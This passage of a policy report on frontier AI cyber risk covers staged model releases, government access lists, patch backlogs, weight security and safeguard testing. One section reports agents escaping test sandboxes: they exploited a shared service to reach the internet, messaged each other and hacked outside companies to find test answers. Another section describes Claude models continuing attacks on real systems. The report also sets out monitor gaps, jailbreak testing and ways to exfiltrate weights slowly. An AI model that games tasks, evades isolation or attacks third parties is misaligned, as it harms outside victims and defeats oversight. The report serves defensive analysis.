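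The provider should set the numerical thresholds for release before the results arrive, when nobody knows which decision they will lead to. Otherwise good ratings can outweigh testers' doubts, as they did with OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. The power to veto a release should belong to someone whose pay does not depend on the launch.

### Project Glasswing and the June shutdown

Anthropic designed its first release of Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, to give defenders a head start. *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

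Partners soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June the company announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also said that releasing such abilities to everyone would require far stronger safeguards against misuse, which no developer had yet built as far as it knew.

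Within ten days, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and pitched it as a safer version of Mythos. Its engineers may have solved the problem quickly. If Anthropic had published its gates in advance, it could have pointed to the result that justified the change.

On 12 June, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 for every customer. The US government had ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. Providers don't normally check nationality, which may be why Americans lost access too.

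Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Restoring the more dangerous model first is consistent with staging, because only a few vetted organisations could use Mythos 5, whereas anyone could have used Fable 5.

Critics disputed the reason for the shutdown. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for the AI security company Corridor, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed it had a factual basis. According to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), Stamos had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable. It revealed no risks beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed.

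That is a strong objection to shutting down Fable 5, since an attacker could have switched models, but a weaker one to limiting Mythos 5, because Stamos's evidence concerned Fable. Even David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who accused Anthropic's chief executive of alarming Washington, saw some truth in the warnings about Mythos's abilities.

#### The approved list

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved customers, which it did not name, although it said Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold. OpenAI expected to broaden access within weeks and did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

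An executive order earlier that month had set up voluntary government vetting of models for up to 30 days before public release, but officials had not finished the framework. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the administration was choosing customers company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight," as quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

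The government lifted its controls on both Anthropic models after weeks of negotiation, but the argument over who decides on releases continued. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said future partner lists would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said the companies alone decide on timing and scope. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme that companies badly wanted to join despite the confusion about it.

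A government may have intelligence about attackers that a company lacks, which is a fair reason to consult it. But a useful restriction comes with a public statement of what evidence would lift it, and the approved list had none.

### Astra and Gemini in the autumn

OpenAI began restricting GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity, before any customer had access to it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks to isolate its training systems and expand monitoring. It did not restart one large training run until 28 August, after new security requirements were in place. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

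The public got Astra that month with strict safeguards, while the approved defenders in Daybreak Blue were still waiting for its advanced cyber abilities in late November. In its September announcement, OpenAI didn't say when it would widen access to those abilities or what evidence it would need first. The delay was reasonable for a model this capable, but security teams couldn't plan for it.

Google moved faster with Gemini 4 Argon. It gave the model to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In thirteen days, a developer can discover that a model refuses too much or breaks customers' software, but it hardly has time to fix many of the flaws found.

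Gemini 4 Carbon also started with restricted access. Only selected users could try it on 28 October, when Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked it first on its index (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). The ranking was good advertising, but most customers could not yet buy the model, which gave the company a reason to open access soon.

### Whether defenders get enough time

Defenders lose their head start when attackers can get a comparable model without safeguards. This may happen early, through a jailbreak or a stolen account, and happens at the latest when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

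In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated this lag for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview had scored 165, and the best closed models had since reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

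In July, AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months in its own tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the lag has broadly held since. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and on three new simulated networks the model did about as well as Mythos 5, which dates from June. Defenders therefore had about seven months between the launch of Glasswing and the day anyone could download a model of that class.

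*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open-weight models had already made restrictions on Mythos pointless. The measurements suggest this claim was about five months too early.

#### How much defenders repaired

Mozilla used its early access well. It fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla has paid engineers and controls its own code, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers and have progressed much more slowly.

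Anthropic reports some of the flaws its models find in open-source software and publishes the totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reports without a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

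Maintainers patched about 99 flaws a month over this period, while Anthropic reported about 650. At that rate of patching, clearing the November backlog would take nearly four years even if no new reports arrived. In six and a half months, the midpoint of Epoch's estimate, maintainers would clear about 14% of it.

Many of the reports were recent, so it is fairer to look only at the 1,596 made by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in that group, 967 of those reports would still have had no patch more than five months later, though some may not have needed one.

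The security firm VulnCheck gives a bleaker account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It reports that Anthropic's ledger, its public list of individual findings, marked only 217 flaws as fixed. That was just 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added almost 12,000 candidate flaws to its total. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), 4,866 flaws had been reported but not marked as fixed.

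*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the two counts of repairs measure different things. The higher figure, 629, includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic, while 217 is the number marked "fixed" in the ledger. The higher figure is the better measure of repair. Neither includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products, so the ledger probably understates what Glasswing achieved. VulnCheck has an interest in the dispute because it sells vulnerability data, but its basic complaint still holds after the correction.

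The backlog also contains mistaken reports. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, often because the maintainers had asked for every report. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, looked at 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. If the same share of all the direct reports were wrong, about 2,700 real flaws would remain, which is still more than two years' work at the current pace.

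Human review is the bottleneck throughout. By October, Anthropic's models had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and staff had reviewed about 6,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service scans projects that sign up and lets their maintainers sort the results. This helps well-staffed projects, but at others it shifts work from Anthropic to volunteers.

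#### When a fix helps the attacker

A patch protects only those who install it, and once it is published, attackers can use it to find the flaw. Working out how to exploit the flaw used to take expertise that few people had. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could independently produce 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches.

Open-weight models can now turn published fixes into exploits too. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits for six Firefox releases from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, at roughly $1,000 per exploit. Software makers have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, because longer staging would not solve this problem.

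Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A short deadline puts pressure on slow maintainers, but it could also expose their users if details become public before a fix is available.

#### What a few months are worth

A six-month head start clearly helps a company like Mozilla, but it would change little for a volunteer project with a hundred unread reports. Money for people to check reports and write patches would help that project more. Anthropic initially committed up to 25 times as much in model credits as in donations to open-source security groups. The credits can pay for writing patches as well as finding flaws, but a volunteer still has to review the result.

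It is harder to tell whether the head start prevented attacks. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Early fixes may have kept that number low, or most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers. VulnCheck favours the second explanation, but its count is consistent with both.

Demand for repair work was also rising as the lag ran out. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a run of critical disclosures that people called "Black October" and cites a report that emergency response teams were under strain. Lambert takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, but it also means that these teams had little spare capacity just before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

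Developers of open-weight models can also stage a release, but only before they publish the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while selected security partners tried the model in controlled environments. Z.ai then published the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which still make organisations register for their strongest hacking models. At the rate in Anthropic's figures, maintainers patch about 45 flaws in two weeks, so the delay allowed some testing but gave defenders little head start.

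### Pressure to widen, and who benefits from waiting

A restricted model costs as much to train as a public one but has far fewer customers, so providers are under pressure to widen access. That pressure grows when a rival catches up. After Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 in July, Sacks wrote that "this is how you lose the AI race" and warned that other countries would not follow American rules. That is a fair objection to long restrictions, but competition does not justify skipping the first few months of restricted access when a provider is well ahead of the open-weight models.

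Gates on public release, including the US vetting period, also do not cover what happens before launch. By then the provider's own agents may have used the model for months, and a gate at launch would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. Staff have good reason to want a new model early, because it speeds up their work. The first gate in the example therefore comes before internal use, and the head of security controls it.

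Early access can favour the companies that receive it. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security services, and as Glasswing partners they could use a tool that smaller competitors lacked. JPMorganChase could look for flaws in its systems before most other banks. The best defence of this selection is that fixing these organisations' software first protects far more people than choosing organisations at random would. Anthropic estimated that for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

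That defence gets weaker the longer the stage lasts. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, but it had room for about 200 organisations. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing with its verification programme in October, which gave other organisations a way to apply. A provider can reduce partners' remaining advantage by publishing its selection criteria, requiring partners to share what they learn about defence, and setting a date to review their exclusive access.

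## Protecting the weights and the places where models are trained and tested

A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the provider's filters, user checks or release gates. Of the controls described so far, only filtering the training data would still hinder the thief.

Stealing a model is also far cheaper than making one. RAND, a US research organisation, notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. To run stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (how its layers fit together), which the weights may reveal.

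A provider is unlikely to recover stolen weights. The US telecommunications agency NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects whether take-down requests can work. Such requests might help against a criminal group that rents computers, but not against a state that has its own.

### Choosing which attackers to stop

The Code's Security Goal must cover insiders and "non-state external threats". Samwald and colleagues define the second group as attackers roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. These attackers start with major attack infrastructure but no access to the target. The provider must add any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do now and will probably do soon. The Code does not name states here, but a provider whose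 model finds unknown flaws in browsers would find it hard to argue that no government would want the model.

The Code's definition of insiders includes disgruntled employees, senior managers, spies who get themselves hired, and AI models that copy their own weights out of storage. It also covers accidental leaks.

The Code defines outside attackers by their number of people and budget, so the minimum gets harder to meet as AI improves. In AISI's December test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against a hardened company network cost $168. Even at one dollar to the euro, €1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 such runs. AISI ran the model without safeguards, which customers could not do, but attackers can download open-weight models that are only months behind. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, also expects AI to strengthen attackers with fewer resources. A provider should therefore plan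 for an attack by ten professionals using today's AI tools.

The Code exempts models weaker than one that anyone can already download, so the exemption covers more models as downloadable models improve. When Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, some older closed models probably became exempt. The Code doesn't specify how to compare two models with different strengths, so a cautious provider would compare them on each dangerous ability. The provider should also check whether the exempt model shares servers with a newer one before relaxing any protection.

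### What Appendix 4 requires

Appendix 4 of the Code lists security objectives and a measure for each. A provider may use a different measure that achieves the same objective, and may phase the measures in as the model becomes more capable.

| Purpose | Main measures | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep ordinary intruders out | Multi-factor login, prompt software updates, email filtering, rules for portable drives, restricted data centres | An attacker uses a flaw nobody has patched |
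| Know where every copy is | A secure register of all devices and locations that hold weights; alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device | Someone made a copy before the register existed |
| Make stolen files unreadable | Strong encryption in storage and in transit, with the keys in a security chip | The model has to be decrypted to run |
| Protect weights in use | Decryption only into temporary memory; confidential computing | The protected hardware has a flaw |
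| Narrow the routes to the weights | Security reviews of every interface, limits on output, access lists checked at least every six months | An approved program has a hidden weakness |
| Reduce insider risk | Background checks, staff training, few people with direct access, sandboxes for models | A trusted employee takes a bribe |
| Notice and respond | Intrusion detection on all networks and devices; a team that acts on alerts | Nobody connects the early signs |

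Confidential computing protects the weights while they are in use and therefore decrypted. The processor holds them in a protected area that even the machine's administrator should be unable to read. It receives the decryption key only after proof that it is running approved software. The Code requires confidential computing only "as appropriate", which gives providers considerable discretion.

Most employees can do their work without being able to copy the weights. A researcher can run or fine-tune a model through an interface that returns results but not the weights. Suppose each person with direct access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year. With 500 such people, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. With 20 people, it is about 2%. Background checks may lower the risk from each person, but cutting the number of people with access is easier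 to verify.

The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Restricting insiders' access also hinders outsiders, since an attacker with an employee's login can do only what the employee could. RAND recommends requiring more than one person to approve sensitive access, so that a single bribed or careless employee cannot grant it alone.

### RAND's five levels

Much of the shared vocabulary for weight security comes from the RAND report. Its researchers consulted 32 experts, identified 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated which attackers could use each one. They then defined five security levels, each including the measures of the levels below it.

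| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multi-factor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
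| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Sites cut off from outside networks, help from counterintelligence services |

The SL5 examples are from *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda. The Code's minimum is closest to SL3, which also covers both criminal groups and insiders. The Model Report must explain how far the provider's protections align with relevant standards or guidance, and Samwald and colleagues name the RAND report as an example. But RAND describes its lists as estimates of the minimum needed for each level, not as a compliance standard. A provider could adopt every SL3 measure and still have a weakness that a crime syndicate could exploit.

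#### Where providers stand

OpenAI and Anthropic both published long accounts of their security work in August 2026, but neither placed itself on this scale. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company must "quickly and dramatically" improve its preparedness, including protection against theft and sabotage. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, although he expected the practice to decline. A company that allows weights on laptops falls short of SL2.

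Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April, when it judged that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and made internal services verify each other's identity. These are the right kinds of measures, but Anthropic did not say how many accounts still have access, which a reviewer would need to know.

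SL5 is still at the planning stage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project in which more than 50 participants, including AI companies, chip suppliers and national security officials, are developing a technical roadmap and a standard. Early work on such a standard focuses on buildings, hardware and other things that take years to prepare, so that companies can have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

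### Slowing a theft by limiting outgoing traffic

The weights of a frontier model take up a terabyte or more, which helps the defender because large files take longer to steal. Copying *S* bytes over a connection that carries *R* bits per second takes 8*S*/*R* seconds. One terabyte therefore takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

A strict bandwidth limit is practical because text needs little bandwidth. At roughly 4 bytes per token, 10 megabits a second carries about 310,000 tokens a second, enough for many conversations at once. Images, video and legitimate transfers of weights between data centres need more, so the provider has to make exceptions and guard them carefully.

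The limit only slows a thief down, and that helps only if somebody notices the theft. In July, OpenAI's agents had unauthorised internet access for 11 days before an alert led the company to investigate. The agents were looking for answers to test questions, but in that time a thief could take about 1.2 terabytes at 10 megabits a second. A provider should therefore base its limit on how long it takes to detect an intruder in drills.

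An attacker can also shrink the file by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the model somewhat less accurate but cuts the transfer time at 10 megabits a second from 9.3 days to 2.3. The attacker might instead spread the transfer over several connections, or send only 1 megabit a second for three months to avoid setting off an alarm. Limiting the total data that leaves the weight servers over a period of months makes all of these transfers harder. A network limit would not stop someone with access to the building from carrying out a drive.

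Some attacks don't move the weights. An intruder could run the model on the provider's own computers, or a competitor could copy some of its abilities through ordinary accounts, as Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing. Others might steal the research methods behind the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways of doing this. Limits on outgoing data would not catch every such theft, because a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can, according to RAND, give away some of these secrets.

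### How models got out of their test environments

A provider also has to keep its models from reaching systems outside their tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed such failures, and the European Commission is preparing formal investigations, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports*. The incidents had different causes, and neither company noticed in time.

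#### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a very hard cyber test of OpenAI models that had fewer safeguards than the models customers use. An internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for most of the activity. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. But all the sandboxes could reach a shared service for installing software, which was connected to the internet. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to get online and also used it to leave each other messages.

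Agents that were stuck on their tasks began searching other companies' systems for answers. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that four other services, which OpenAI did not name, were also affected. By 19 July the agents had administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

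OpenAI had missed several chances to stop this. Agents first messaged each other on 12 May, and an internal team saw both the messages and forbidden internet access later that month. When heavy agent activity brought the shared service down in early July, the leaders of the security response did not know what that team had seen. Staff rebuilt the service, closed the route they knew about and restarted the tests, and the agents were back online by 8 July.

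Monitoring failed because it did not cover these tests, although OpenAI was already reading its models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate probably overstates how well the monitors work, since OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the incident. The actual alert, on 19 July, was an ordinary security one about unusual use of login credentials. OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, four days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

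The test itself made matters worse because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. This gave agents that rarely give up a strong reason to look for another way to succeed. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. In later experiments, models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. But capability tests have to leave some safeguards off, so they depend more heavily on isolation.

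Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, analysed the incident, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The missed warnings in May and the final week inside OpenAI's network fall outside those dates, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's word for them. The company says the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its understanding.

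#### Anthropic's models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest case was in April.

The test machines were online, so these models did not have to break out of any isolation. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about internet access. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access and was in a simulation, so it treated real systems as part of the exercise.

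In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of real data and carried on after recognising that the target was real. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. The third and newest model stopped once it worked out that its target was real, though Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

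Anthropic identified all three incidents within a day of starting to look. The two victims it could reach had not noticed them. Before the review, Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of test transcripts afterward, which is a poor way to find something this rare. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs, and a 10% sample would have missed all of them more than half the time.

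Checking before each test whether a machine could reach an outside address would have been much easier. Neither company had made sure that somebody checked the connection. A lack of security expertise is an unlikely explanation, because Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

The incidents also show that the Code's description of sandboxes is incomplete. Appendix 4 lists them as protection against a model copying its own weights out, but in July the people at risk were outsiders and the weights were not the target. A provider that designs its sandboxes only to protect its own property may overlook what a model can do with an open connection.

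### What the companies changed

OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on tasks where they could run code or use online tools. It then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, not all training, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

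The new network controls address the weakness that the agents used. Breaking into one service should no longer give access to the internet or to other internal networks. Monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore continue for an hour after detection, which is a long time for a model that can attack at machine speed. OpenAI says it eventually aims to make shutdown automatic in severe cases.

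Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It built a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape. When the classifier flags an action, the system blocks it before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

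It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision, so that the tester can fix any weakness.
- The tester confirms that each task can be solved.
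- The prompt states what is off limits as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") and not as a claim about the environment, which may turn out to be false.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and a run that breaks the limits ends.

The rule about solvable tasks would also have helped at OpenAI. The supervised escape attempt is the most useful of the five for finding unknown flaws, because it uses the same abilities that make the model dangerous. The test is less reliable if the model does not use those abilities fully.

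Anthropic tightened security for its clusters and sandboxes in April, but it admits that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. A provider's list of places to protect should therefore include every contractor and partner that can run a model with reduced safeguards.

### The cost, and the limits of what a company can do

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors, and says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Neither company has published how much research time it lost. Tighter access also causes smaller daily delays, because researchers who could once copy a model freely now have to wait for approval or work through a slower interface.

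A company that slows its research for security may fall behind if its competitors don't do the same. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its models over cyber risks. It also noted that in February Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause training. Anthropic now wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development. Until that exists, competition is a reason to automate security checks and build them in early, when they delay research least.

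Even a company willing to pay may be unable to keep out a leading state. *AI Security Priorities* argues that SL5 needs powers that only governments have, such as counterintelligence against foreign agents. It also says companies have little incentive to pay for SL5, because each extra layer of security costs more while much of the benefit goes to society. RAND lists serious breaches at US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, even though all of them had invested heavily in security. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

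This is a good argument against promising SL5, but a poor one for stopping at SL2. RAND judged that only eight of the 38 routes were probably feasible for state-level attackers and not for weaker ones, so most of the defences a company needs against a state are probably also worth having against criminals and insiders. Delaying a theft helps too. If open-weight models trail by about half a year, keeping a thief away from a new model for that long prevents much of the harm its theft would cause. An intruder who stays in the network undetected is worse, because they can take each new model as the company finishes it.

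Government help could close part of the remaining gap, and Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5. But RAND warns that a company's weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services run domestic operations. A company that relies more on a government for security also has to trust that government more with the model.

A provider that cannot stop a leading state from stealing its model should say so in its Security Goal. The Code still requires the provider to show that the risk from theft is acceptable, so it has to estimate what such a state could do with the stolen model. The weights are worth stealing long before any customer uses them, so if the risk is unacceptable, the provider needs stronger security before it finishes training the model.

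## Testing whether the controls work

Anthropic thought its test machines were offline when they were online, and OpenAI's monitors did not cover the tests in which its agents broke out. Both companies had a suitable control on paper. A provider finds gaps like these by testing its controls under conditions close to real use.

Appendix 3.3 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists three questions that these tests must take into account:

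- How far does the control work as planned?
- How far has anyone got round it, switched it off or subverted it?
- How likely is its effectiveness to change?

A filter might catch 95% of the provider's test prompts, fail against a jailbreak that someone posted last week, and get weaker when the provider lets users upload images. The Code requires the most thorough tests for the controls that the release decision depends on. If a provider argues that its filters stop criminals from getting exploits, it should spend most of its testing effort on those filters.

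### The order of work

For the hospital attack, a test could go as follows.

1. State a claim that a test could disprove. "Our filters are robust" is too vague. "A criminal using the public product cannot get a working exploit for an unpatched flaw in server software" is specific enough.
2. Fix the attacker's skill, time and budget, such as one person with basic IT skills, four weeks and €5,000. The testers need at least as much of each, or their failure to break in proves little.
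3. Attack the whole stack of controls, then each layer alone. The first test shows what a criminal could get from the product. The second shows which layers did the blocking and whether they share weaknesses.
4. Give the same tasks to a copy of the model without safeguards. If that copy cannot write the exploit either, the safeguards have not been tested. If it can, its answers provide a standard for judging partial successes.
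5. Repair what failed.
6. Retest with the old attack, with variations on it, and with new attacks by people who have not seen the repair.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show why the last step needs all three kinds of attack. Jailbreaks that had worked on earlier models produced no qualifying exploits on a benchmark, and neither did systematic variations on known attacks. But OpenAI also searched for new methods, and these did get the model to help write exploits. A provider that had rerun only its old tests would have released the model with those weaknesses. One part of this automated testing used about 200,000 GPU-hours just to run the model being attacked.

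The Code also requires the tests themselves to be accurate in the test setting, a good guide to behaviour outside it, and reproducible by other people. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. They had Astra try again on the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. The second run showed that the result also applied to the browser people use.

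Testers need enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. They also need enough computing power to repeat their runs and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal signals.

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, describes a similar process for controls against misuse. The developer states its requirements, lists its safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. AISI includes "maintenance safeguards", which keep the other controls effective over time and which testers can easily overlook. For example, if a provider promises to fix new jailbreaks within a day, a tester should report one without warning and time the response.

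### Evidence that suits each control

| Control | Suitable test | Results to report |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Fine-tune the model on the missing subject; separately, put the missing papers in the prompt | Training needed to match an unfiltered copy; score with the papers supplied |
| Refusals | New attacks with the outer filters switched off | Share refused, for each number of attempts; harmless requests refused |
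| Input and output monitors | Harmful exchanges mixed into ordinary traffic | Catch rate and false-positive rate at the same threshold |
| User checks | Sign-ups with false identities; attempts to share or resell an approved account | Share that succeed; time and money per account; genuine applicants rejected |
| Staged release | A drill in which staff must withdraw a capability | Time until the last user loses it |
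| Isolation of models | Supervised escape attempts | Ways out found; time until an alert |
| Protecting the weights | An authorised break-in that tries to copy a dummy file | How far the attackers got; time until someone noticed |

Estimating a monitor's catch rate takes a reasonably large sample. If the monitor catches 95 of 100 harmful exchanges, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 89% to 98%. Estimating its false-positive rate takes far more data because false alarms should be rare. At a rate of 0.05%, a sample of 5,000 harmless conversations would produce only two or three false alarms. Estimating that rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 770,000 conversations, so the provider will probably have to measure it on live traffic.

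People testing user checks generally cannot legally forge passports or buy stolen identities. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) suggest having a separate team try lawful ways to get past the checks and asking experts to estimate how much unlawful ones would help. That estimate may matter more than the test if a convincing false identity is cheap on the black market.

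For security, the Code lists frequent red-teaming, outside reviews where the provider lacks expertise, and periodic tests of staff integrity. An integrity test might be a staged offer of money for a colleague's login. Break-in tests should start both from outside the company and from an ordinary employee's account, because the Security Goal covers outsiders and insiders.

### Expert time as a measure

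If experts eventually break both a weak safeguard and a strong one, a test that records only whether each was broken can't show which is stronger. Many testers therefore record how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Longer times mean more effort for attackers, and the provider can track them from one model to the next.

The best-known result comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. AISI tested whether two leading systems, released six months apart, could be made to help with biological misuse. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. Getting past the second system's safeguards took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

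The increase is probably real, but its size is very uncertain because each system was tested only once. A crude model assumes that an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of work on a given system. Under that model, if the two systems were equally strong, the second test would still take at least 42 times as long as the first about 2% of the time. The same model gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 1,600 for the true ratio.

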